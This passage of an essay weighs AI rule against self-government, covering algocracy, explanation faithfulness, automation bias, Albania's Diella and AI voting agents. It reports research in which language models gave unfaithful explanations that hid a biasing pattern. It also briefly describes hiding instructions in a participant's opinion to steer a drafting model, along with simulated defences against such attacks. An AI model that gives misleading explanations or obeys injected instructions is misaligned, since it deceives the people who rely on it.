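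Another option is to improve people's abilities with drugs or brain implants. If everyone had access to them, they might reduce the gap between experts and other citizens. But raising everyone to the level of today's cleverest people would not help them follow a calculation with billions of parts. The technology would also have to arrive in time and reach people who are not rich.

Some campaigners favour sousveillance, in which citizens record the authorities with cameras and other devices. A family could then document how officials had treated it. Danaher objects that recordings supply data without explaining it. A video of the planning office would not show why the software chose one street over another.

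Danaher's last option is a partnership between each person and a personal algorithm. A private AI assistant could explain the systems that governed its user's life. But governments and large companies would still have the most data, and most people would need somebody else to build the assistant. When Danaher wrote in 2016, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but strong human players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. He warns that citizens with good assistants might likewise do best by deferring to them, and would then understand no more than before. Merging human minds with computers might solve this, but he considers the idea highly speculative and doubts that there would still be individual citizens as we know them.

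Danaher thinks the most promising answer is to combine a legal right to review with enhancement, which could include partnerships with AI. The law would limit governments to systems that some people could understand, and enhancement would help everyone else understand them too.

### Systems that explain themselves

Danaher wrote before language models could answer questions about their own recommendations. A riverside resident could now ask a system why it favoured moving the district and get an answer in plain words, without an expert to translate. She could ask as many further questions as she liked, including what would change the recommendation. This weakens Danaher's claim that reliance on algorithms must reduce understanding. In some cities, people might understand flood policy better than they did under human planners.

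But a clear explanation can be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose the system says it chose the move because of the risk to life, but it would have chosen the barrier if the houses had been more expensive. Its explanation would be unfaithful. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on new questions. The models became more likely to choose A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation doesn't show that they do. Pournaras and colleagues still count the difficulty of explaining a black-box system's actions among the technical limits of AI in government.

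A defender of AI could say that faithfulness matters less than it seems. People often misremember or invent their own motives, and courts judge an official decision largely by the reasons given for it. If risk to life is a good enough reason to move the district, residents can check the figures and accept the decision without knowing how the system reached it.

This works better for a single decision than for a ruler that makes thousands. If house prices secretly influence the system, it will treat poor and rich districts differently, yet each explanation may look acceptable on its own. The city would have to test for this by giving the system pairs of cases that differ only in house prices. Residents could not detect the bias by talking to the system, since people in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing false claims.

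Danaher requires both comprehension and participation, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would provide only comprehension. A family could understand exactly why the system was evicting it and still have no way to influence the decision.

### Who owes the residents an explanation

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For example, a mayor who hides her reasons for clearing the district may break a duty to account for her decisions and deprive the families of a fair chance to contest them.

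He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way. A mayor can owe someone an explanation, but it is doubtful that software can. If software has no duty to explain its decisions, it breaks no duty by being opaque, and the usual argument against secretive rulers has less force. Volkov concludes that critics of government by algorithm need another basis for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes a related complaint, that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on what political philosophers have written about it.

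Volkov's reply is strongest against the idea that opacity is bad in itself, and much weaker against Danaher when people have put the system in charge. A council that let an AI decide on evictions would still owe the families an explanation, just as it would if it had hired a contractor. If it chose a system that nobody could explain, the council would have broken its duty, even if the software had no duties. Volkov's puzzle remains for a complete handover, after which no human official could account for the decision or change it. Even then, the people who arranged the handover could have wronged those who came after them.

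### Equality under a ruler that is not a person

Some philosophers object to unequal political power because of what it does to relations between people. Christiano's argument from public equality is one version of this objection. Niko Kolodny's version is that people have a complaint when others stand above them in a social hierarchy, and that having more power over common decisions is one way of standing above someone. If graduates had two votes each and everyone else had one, the others would be the graduates' political inferiors, and they would have this complaint even if the graduates governed kindly and well.

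This objection would apply even if everyone agreed that the graduates were wiser. Their rule might then pass Estlund's acceptability test, but the other residents would still be inferiors.

An AI may not be able to make anyone an inferior in this sense. The river has great power over the riverside families, but it does not look down on them, and they do not have to flatter it. Kolodny objects to being below other people, and if an AI with no interests or social position of its own made every decision, no resident would be below another. An AI might even end some hierarchies, because the families would no longer have to plead with a councillor who lived on the hill.

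Christiano's version is harder to satisfy because equal votes show that the city takes each person's judgement seriously. A city that ignored everyone's judgement would treat its residents equally but would not show them this respect. A defender of AI could reply that giving little weight to opinions that really are less reliable insults no one, provided the rule is the same for everyone. The reply is more convincing for flood forecasts than for decisions about what residents should value. If AI systems became conscious beings with interests of their own, they might count as persons, and all human beings would then live under the rule of another group.

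Even if the AI is nobody's superior, the people who control it may be. Somebody trains the system, chooses its aims, decides when to update it and can perhaps switch it off. If three engineers can raise the weight it gives to house prices and the riverside families cannot, the engineers have a one-sided power over the families. This is the rule by a human elite that Danaher warned of, and it might be worse than Mill's scheme of extra votes, because the residents could at least count the votes.

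The objection is much weaker if the residents control the system through equal votes. They could elect the council that sets its aims, require it to publish every change and keep the power to replace the system. The engineers would then resemble civil servants. But the residents would have to judge for themselves whether the system's aims were right, so this solution keeps part of the majority rule that the AI was supposed to replace. If a company kept control instead, its owners could be superior to everyone in the city.

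### How people react when they lose

People's acceptance of a decision does not make it legitimate, but Lippert-Rasmussen's argument depends on how willingly they comply. Political scientists call the acceptance of an unwelcome result "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it.

The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform. Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a simulated decision, which was always designed to go against them. The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, another saw an interactive display of other people's views, a third did both, and the fourth did neither.

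The display placed each interviewed person on a chart by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. The model's predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time on average. Participants could read summaries and hear recordings of other people's experiences. Everyone who saw the display had to look at three people with different views before going on to the result.

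The effects below are for people who had not had the interview, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing the display | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input counted | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

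The evidence for the two smaller effects is weaker because neither reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The display did not measurably change people's support for the proposals. They trusted the process more but still disagreed with the result.

The AI interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display, which the estimates imply raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had already been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a city that interviews every riverside family and then clears the district anyway might make some of them angrier.

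The researchers also interviewed 22 participants afterwards. One who had given an interview during the process but had not seen the display said that when a decision went the right way, "they must have listened", but that a defeat would not feel like being heard. Others wanted to know who had voted each way and why. Some who had not seen the display called the process rigged.

They had a point, because the researchers had selected people who were predicted to oppose whatever the participant wanted, so that the display would match the result. Participants who saw this selection trusted the process more, although the researchers had fixed its outcome in advance. That was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it also means that a convincing display can make people trust a process that does not deserve it.

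An AI did not make the decision in any of the four groups. Participants believed they had lost to other people, whose voices some of them had heard, and the comparison group saw almost nothing between voting and losing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a city's residents would accept defeat by an AI as readily as defeat in a referendum. The 2021 survey about replacing politicians with AI cannot show this either, because its respondents had not yet lost anything to an AI.

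## What a majority must still do to govern itself

If the flood city holds a referendum when an AI would have chosen better, people who would otherwise have lived may drown. Anyone who still prefers the referendum has to explain what the residents gain by deciding for themselves.

Supporters of self-rule often point to colonial rule. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain, ran a newspaper with the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Few people today think Britain could have earned the right to stay by running the railways better. But colonial officials governed largely in Britain's interest and treated Africans as inferiors, and an AI might do neither. The comparison therefore can't show whether self-rule would still matter under a competent, kind ruler that treated no one as inferior.

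Lechterman writes that people might feel alienated from a world shaped by policies they did not make themselves, even if those policies served them well. He finds it unclear how much this matters, and thinks many people would accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

### A people's moral record

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. For instance, the complaint that voter exams favour some groups fails because everyone would lose the vote. Lechterman doubts that even the argument from social equality would apply to an AI. If AI rule escapes these objections and is still wrong, it must have some other fault, which rule by human experts may share.

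Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Under AI rule, a woman in the riverside district could still look after her neighbour's children. But the city's residents could not decide together to pay higher taxes for thirty years so that one in twenty of them could keep their homes. If the AI imposed the same tax, the families would be just as safe, but the residents would not have done anything generous together.

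People without political power can still achieve things together. In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, although most of them could not vote. People ruled by an AI could still found charities and campaign for causes. But they could not abolish a practice by law themselves, and a ruler that already knew the right answer would have little reason to listen to their campaigns. Donahue's objection is therefore most convincing for achievements that need the force of law.

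Following good advice can also be an achievement. A smoker who quits on a doctor's orders has done something difficult, while a patient who sleeps through an operation has not. If an AI told the residents what the riverside families would lose, and they then voted to pay for the barrier, they would deserve credit for the sacrifice. They would deserve much less if they approved whatever the AI recommended without asking why. Handing over power might itself be a wise and difficult choice, but it would be the city's last achievement in governing itself.

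A majority that is free to act well can also act cruelly, and other people suffer when it does. Its chance to act well is therefore hard to accept as a justification for avoidable deaths. Mountaineers may refuse a helicopter ride to the summit because they accept the risk themselves. In the flood city, most voters live on higher ground, so they would be keeping their chance to act well by putting the riverside families at risk. A majority that knowingly let its neighbours drown for this reason would have little to be proud of.

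The objection is more persuasive when the AI's plan would be only slightly better, or when the people at risk want to keep the vote. It still allows AI to do a lot. No one is morally worse for letting software close the floodgates at night, provided the residents decided whom the gates should protect and how much to spend on them.

### Being recognised

Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, worries that AI rule would deny people recognition. He draws on Francis Fukuyama, who revived Hegel's idea that people want others to acknowledge them as free and equal. Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy is stable because it satisfies this desire. Sorota sees populism as the resentment of people who believe that distant elites decide their fate, and he expects AI rule to deepen that resentment. He thinks an official can respect or insult a citizen, but an algorithm can do neither.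 He also thinks better explanations would not help, because the decisions would still be imposed on people.

This is uncertain as a prediction. People who resent politicians might prefer a machine, as many respondents in the 2021 survey did. An AI that interviewed residents might also make them feel recognised, since interviews made people feel more heard in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues.

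The moral version of the argument does not depend on these feelings. When the hill residents have to win a vote, they have to treat the riverside families as people whose agreement is worth seeking. If an AI decided instead, it could always be polite to the families while their neighbours never had to think about them. But the hill residents can win a vote without persuading everyone, so they could ignore one voter in twenty. Sorota complains that voting every few years leaves citizens as spectators. His argument therefore supports more participation than most democracies offer now, and gives little support to elections alone.

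### Authorising decisions

Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a people must authorise its important decisions. He compares a government to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have ordered the same furniture later. If the employer had told the assistant to decide such things, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer would still not have made the decisions.

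Slater imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru designs policies from data about what everyone wants, and politicians get into the habit of adopting them. When a politician departs from its advice, with bad results, the outraged public votes to let Landru decide everything. Slater assumes that its policies are excellent and match what people would choose if they were well informed. He thinks these people have still lost something, because autonomy requires them to be responsible for the shape of their lives. He borrows this account of autonomy from the philosopher Ben Colburn and applies it to groups.

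Autonomy describes how a people lives over a long period, so the public must have a say regularly rather than vote once to hand over power. People must also be able to know what they are authorising and why. Not everybody has to understand the AI's explanation, because those who do can explain it to others. Slater would let an AI draft laws if the public then voted on them.

This gives the city a reason to hold a referendum even though, in the earlier calculations, a random panel of a thousand residents would be almost as accurate. Slater makes the same objection to Alexander Guerrero's proposal for single-subject legislatures of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. Such a panel could write the plan, but the whole public should ratify it. Ireland did something similar on abortion, holding a referendum after a citizens' assembly had considered the issue.

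Existing democracies do not fully meet Slater's standard, since most voters know nothing about most of the laws their representatives pass. He counts electing representatives as authorisation, and he does not say exactly how often people must vote or how specific the question put to them must be. By that standard, a public that regularly re-elected an AI and understood its programme might authorise its decisions about as well as voters now authorise those of their representatives.

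### One vote among millions

A sceptic might say that this exaggerates what a vote gives anyone. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and pollsters expect 52% to support the barrier, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that one more vote would decide the result is about 1 in 136,000. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimate that the average chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election was about 1 in 60 million.

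Good AI government, by contrast, could change an individual's life a great deal. A nurse in the riverside district might get a safer house, a shorter journey to work and enough money to retrain. She would have far more control over her own life, but would lose a vote that was almost certain never to change a result. Democracy would not guarantee that she lived only under laws she agreed with, either. Estlund points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will "would also be a right against democracy."

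The sceptic is right that each voter has almost no influence, but voters can still control the outcome together. If most residents changed their minds about the barrier, a binding referendum would change what the city built, whereas under AI rule their change of mind might have no effect.

The nurse's new freedom would also depend on a ruler she could not remove. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Whether this argument applies to an AI depends on how sure people can be that its values will stay the same, and on whether anyone else can change them.

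The sceptic's argument is harder to answer when it concerns people who lose every vote. The riverside families belong to a collective that controls the outcome, but they rarely get what they want. Some of them might reasonably rather be governed by a good AI than by their neighbours. That would also be a reason to strengthen minority rights under majority rule, and doing so would take less away from everyone else than handing decisions to an AI.

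### What real control requires

A government can hold regular votes that change nothing. For a majority's control to be more than nominal, at least five conditions seem necessary.

The majority must be able to set the aims and put questions on the agenda. If planning software drops a plan to raise houses on stilts before residents see it, they can't choose it. A formal right to propose laws does not guarantee this control. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines an AI, paid for by hidden backers, that finds a source of public anxiety and drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation. Citizens might sign the petition, but the proposal would have come from the AI and its backers.

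Enough people must also understand the main reasons for a decision. If the public doesn't know why the AI chose the barrier, it can't tell when those reasons no longer hold. This requirement overlaps with Danaher's demand for comprehension, but its purpose here is practical.

A majority must have more than one workable option to choose from. If the city has prepared only the AI's plan and the next flood season is two months away, voting against that plan would leave the city with no flood protection.

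A majority's refusal must take effect while it can still change the outcome. A vote to save the district comes too late if bulldozers have already demolished it.

Finally, the majority must be able to take power back. This requires a legal procedure and people who can do the work the AI has been doing. If no engineer in the city has designed a flood defence for twenty years, the residents may be unable to manage without the AI even though they have the right to dismiss it.

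### Four arrangements

AI advice before a referendum can meet all five conditions. Even if many residents follow the advice without much thought, they keep control as long as they could ignore it next time and would notice if they had a reason to. Their control is weaker if the same AI also writes the question, picks the options and explains them to everyone. The council could have human planners prepare a rival plan and publish it at the same time as the AI's.

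Under a popular veto, the AI decides and the residents can overturn its decision. Switzerland already has a similar check on human legislators. Citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. But a veto doesn't let people propose decisions of their own.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power remains with whoever makes the proposals when voters can only accept or veto them. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend £40 million on flood defences and judges any other budget by how far it is from that figure. If a veto would leave the city with no defences, this voter will accept anything under £80 million. An AI that gave safety more weight than the residents did could therefore win approval for almost twice what they wanted, in every vote. If a veto meant that the city spent £30 million instead, the AI could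 get at most just under £50 million. Allowing residents to put their own budget on the ballot would remove most of this advantage.

The number of decisions also affects how much control residents have. If the AI made a thousand decisions a year and residents voted on ten, their control would depend on whether somebody noticed the ten that mattered most.

Voters would have about as much formal control over an elected AI president, Scott Alexander's example, as they have over a human one. But Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famines relies on politicians wanting to keep their jobs, and an AI that wanted nothing for itself would not have that motive. Voters would have to rely on its good values and on their power to replace it. Replacing it might become difficult if it were more persuasive than any challenger, or if few people had experience running a ministry after three terms.

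A permanent handover fails the last two conditions by definition, even if the AI asks everyone each morning what they want and nearly always provides it. It also differs from constitutional limits on later generations, which defenders might cite as a precedent. Germany's constitution puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment, but this protects the power of future majorities to decide other questions, a power that a handover would remove.

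Slater considers a milder arrangement, in which people vote every fifty years on whether Landru should continue. Someone who was 17 at one vote would have no say over the government until the next, at age 67. A city that wanted to remain able to return to self-government would need to vote much more often and keep training people to govern.

### Deference and loss of skill

Several of these arrangements assume that people will object when the AI is wrong. Studies of other work give reason to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to below 50%.

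Officials do not always defer to software more than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, including when other evidence gave them reason to doubt the prediction. However, the civil servants took part soon after a scandal over automated decisions, which may have made them unusually careful.

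In that scandal, the Dutch government used automated systems to look for benefit fraud, with little human intervention. Sorota recounts that the government falsely accused more than 20,000 families, and that the affair helped bring it down in 2021. Humans made the harm worse by demanding that families repay large sums over small mistakes. Officials had the authority to stop, but for years that authority did not protect the families. Sorota describes how, in any office, the software's recommendation can become the default and then the rule, until the clerk who could override it has forgotten how.

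There is some evidence of such forgetting among doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

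*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI keeps people from learning a new skill. In it, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, as those who asked it to explain concepts did better than those who let it write the code.

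The public may also check less. Sorota cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google searches, in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it did not. The summary may have answered their question, so they weren't necessarily worse informed. But a resident who reads only a summary of the flood plans is less likely to come across the engineer who disagrees with it.

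These studies suggest that a legal right to override an AI is weak protection unless people practise using it, though none measured how voters or councillors behave over many years with a political AI. The city could plant deliberate errors among the AI's recommendations and count how many its officials caught. It could also have its engineers design one project in ten without AI. Both measures would cost money and might produce a few worse drains, and the expense would become harder to defend as the AI improved.

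### AI candidates and Albania's "minister"

Nobody has yet won an election by promising to let an AI decide everything. Lechterman mentions two chatbots, Alisa, which was put forward against Vladimir Putin in Russia's 2018 presidential election, and SAM, which was developed with similar aims in New Zealand. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the YouTuber behind Alisa's campaign organised a petition, but there is no sign that he tried to register the candidacy. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve". He would have taken the seat himself, but he promised to let a chatbot and its users guide his votes in Parliament. He received 179 votes.

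In September 2025 Albania appeared to go further when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services, as a minister who would take charge of public tenders. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes him as saying, "she has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania." He promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

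The legal arrangement was more modest, since a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama said the government was not giving Diella responsibility for governing or final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays a report from *El País*. He described its job as processing data and giving quick answers.

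Even that job was still mostly a plan a year later. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that its managers had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

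Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, which has not been proven in court. ABC Color reports no evidence that anyone used Diella to do this. The case still shows the weakness in Rama's remark about cousins, because the people who control an AI have relatives and friends even if the software has none.

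Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be a software platform with no legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. The court also found that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds the power remains accountable for what they do with the system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court said institutions must supervise such systems and be able to suspend them if someone may have manipulated the data.

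The court rejected the case because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had used, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*. It did not declare Diella's appointment constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

In mid-November 2026 Diella was still appearing as a minister. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports a video message in which the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement. But human officials decide who wins Albania's contracts, by law and, as far as anyone has shown, in practice, so Albanians have not lost control to an AI. The more immediate danger is that an official could blame the avatar for a decision people made. The court's insistence on a responsible official addresses that danger.

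AI has had more influence on government where it holds no official title. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe an American programme that pays vendors to use AI to reject requests for wasteful medical treatment. They also report that a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI by the end of 2024.

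In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law that AI had written entirely. A councillor had asked ChatGPT to draft a rule about stolen water meters, and he told his colleagues this only after they had approved it unanimously. They had been free to read, amend or reject the text, so the council kept its control over that law. If the councillor had also asked ChatGPT which of the city's problems deserved a law, the council would have had much less control over its agenda, and its members would have had no way of knowing.

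## AI systems that speak or vote for citizens

Another proposal would leave the majority in charge and have AI carry out its wishes. The flood city would use AI to find out whether most residents want the barrier or the move, or it would let AI agents vote for them. An excellent flood forecaster could be useless at this, because an AI representative has to be right about what a particular person or public wants.

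Engineers could train one model on the preferences of the whole public, or give every citizen an AI agent that votes on their behalf. These agents could also deliberate with each other. Citizens could instead write down their own views and let an AI draft statements that many of them accept.

### One model of the whole public

To build a single model, the city would ask a sample of residents to choose between pairs of policies, such as raising houses on stilts or building the barrier, and record each person's age, education and district. Engineers would then fine-tune a language model, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the recorded choices well. For each new proposal, the model would estimate how each kind of resident would choose. The system would add up these estimates, weighted by the number of residents of each kind, and adopt the option with the highest total.

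Slater's imaginary computer Landru works in roughly this way, and some chatbot candidates have offered voters something similar. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022 (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*).

No part of such a model represents an individual resident, so a resident can't look up a choice attributed to her and correct it. If the model underestimates support for the stilts, she can complain, or the public can overrule it in an ordinary vote.

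### One voting agent per citizen

In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent, an idea he called augmented democracy. Parties offer voters bundles of policies, so someone who likes one party's flood plan and another's tax policy has to give up one of them. Bundles save voters the work of studying every policy. Gudiño-Rosero argues that agents could save them that work while letting them choose policy by policy.

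*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a simple system in which each citizen trains an agent on their opinions, ethical intuitions and spending preferences. Each agent reads every bill and casts one vote on it, and the majority wins, as in a referendum. Citizens decide how much freedom their agent has and when to vote themselves. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who pursues a client's interests with knowledge the client lacks, rather than to a copy of the client.

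In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a parliament of AI representatives that also negotiate with each other. A citizen could train an agent by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and the few points on which they disagree. The agents would then bargain for thousands of hours. For example, the riverside families' agents might support a new road on the hill in return for votes for the barrier. Citizens could always override their agent and vote directly.

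Alexander has in mind the ballot measures that interest groups sponsor in California. His hypothetical End Homelessness Act spends one cent on homelessness and, in a clause near the bottom, gives its sponsors $10 billion. An AI agent that read the whole text would catch the trick, and most voters would be glad it did.

His agents would vote as their owners would if they were cleverer and better informed. This is harder to test than a prediction of how the owners would vote today, because researchers can compare a predicted vote with a real one but cannot observe what a person would think after thousands of hours of study they never do.

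### Agents that deliberate

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents discuss questions for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. It also ranks all the proposed statements.

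The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and has a procedure for cases where none beats all the others. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return and move it. Users can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the site recalculates the winner. Each week, the site emails each user something their agent has done that another AI model judged likely to misrepresent them.

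Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that an agent can represent a person without copying them, as long as it leads to the same collective result as the person would have. Suppose a riverside resident would have written three angry paragraphs against the move. Her agent could represent her with one calm sentence if that sentence would change the group's decision in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned language models on discussions among small groups of people in Britain and report that training such representatives is feasible.

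Their standard suits a designer who cares about the decision, but a system can meet it while serving individuals badly. If two residents disagree and each one's agent votes the way the other wanted, the total is the same but both residents have been misrepresented.

Agents can also speak for elected representatives. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss members of parliament from records covering 2003 to 2023, and had agents from the same party discuss twelve projects that later went to a popular vote. The agents' joint statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, but mainly for left and centre parties.

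### Statements that many people can accept

In the last design, people state their own views and the AI looks for common ground. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A few people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that would win a vote based on those predictions. Participants then criticise the winner, and the system revises it. According to Jarrett and colleagues, participants never see each other's opinions or criticisms.

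Low and colleagues report that participants in a large British study preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a good result for a drafting tool, but people may like a statement because it avoids the issue that divides them. A city facing floods that agreed to "protect every family" would still have to choose between building the barrier and moving.

Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, a theory for producing a set of statements instead of a single one. A language model estimates how much each person would agree with a statement, and drafts new statements for groups with similar views. An algorithm then selects a set that gives each large enough group its own statement. With five statements, a group with a common view would need to include about a fifth of the public to be guaranteed one. The riverside families are one in twenty, so the set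 might need twenty statements to guarantee them one.

The voting rule also affects which statement wins. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares rules by how far the winning statement falls short of a proportional veto, under which a tenth of voters can together block roughly the tenth of statements they like least. Among the standard rules, the Borda count, which gives a statement points according to its place in each ranking, did best. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, came next. Plurality voting did worst because it counts only first choices, so a statement that 30% of people love and everyone else hates can win.

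A participant can reject the draft, and it has no force until the residents or the council adopt it. But people have to read and write, which is the work that personal agents are supposed to save them. Someone could also attack the drafting model by hiding instructions in an opinion, for example to ignore everyone who mentions the stilts. Gudiño-Rosero has simulated such attacks on data from a British deliberation and tested defences against them.

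### Predicting Brazilian voters

The most detailed early test of augmented democracy used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro, on the right. In a study first published in 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then gave each model the traits of a person from the other half, such as age, education and political orientation, and had it predict which policy in a pair that person had chosen.

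The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right about 70% of the time, and BERT, an older and simpler model, did no better than chance.

A tougher baseline, which the researchers call the bundle rule, predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The researchers compared it with each of the six models on four combinations of voter and policy, and the models did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When people on the left chose one of Lula's policies, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same programme, where the bundle rule makes no prediction.

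These models were given only a general description of each person, with none of that person's choices, so the results are better evidence about a model of the whole public than about a personal agent that has interviewed its owner.

The researchers also tested the models on the group's overall preferences. They calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings it won, and compared the win rates in a small sample with those among all 267 volunteers. They measured the match by R², the square of the correlation, which is 100% for a perfect linear match. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised R² to about 75%. When the real sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

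The method therefore helped most when the researchers had surveyed very few people. A council that can afford to survey more residents needs it much less. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, and the study did not try to predict national preferences.

### When individual errors cancel

A model can get a quarter of individual choices wrong and still improve an estimate for the group, because its mistakes can cancel out, just as independent voters' mistakes do.

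Suppose 100,000 residents of the flood city have agents, and 52,000 of them want the barrier while 48,000 want the move. Each agent has a 20% chance of casting the wrong vote, whichever side its owner is on. About 10,400 of the barrier supporters' agents vote for the move, and about 9,600 of the move supporters' agents vote for the barrier. The barrier still wins with about 51,200 votes, so the result matches what the majority wants even though the agents misrepresented about 20,000 people.

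Now suppose the agents are much more accurate, but all their errors favor the move. Agents whose owners want the barrier vote wrongly 5% of the time, and the other agents never do. These errors shift 2,600 votes to the move, so the barrier gets 49,400 and loses. The agents are right 97.4% of the time but produce the wrong result, even though agents that were right only 80% of the time produced the correct one.

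Random errors can also do harm, because they pull every result towards an even split. This matters when a decision needs more than a bare majority. If 75% of residents supported a project that required two-thirds, agents with a 20% error rate would report about 65% support, and the project would fail.

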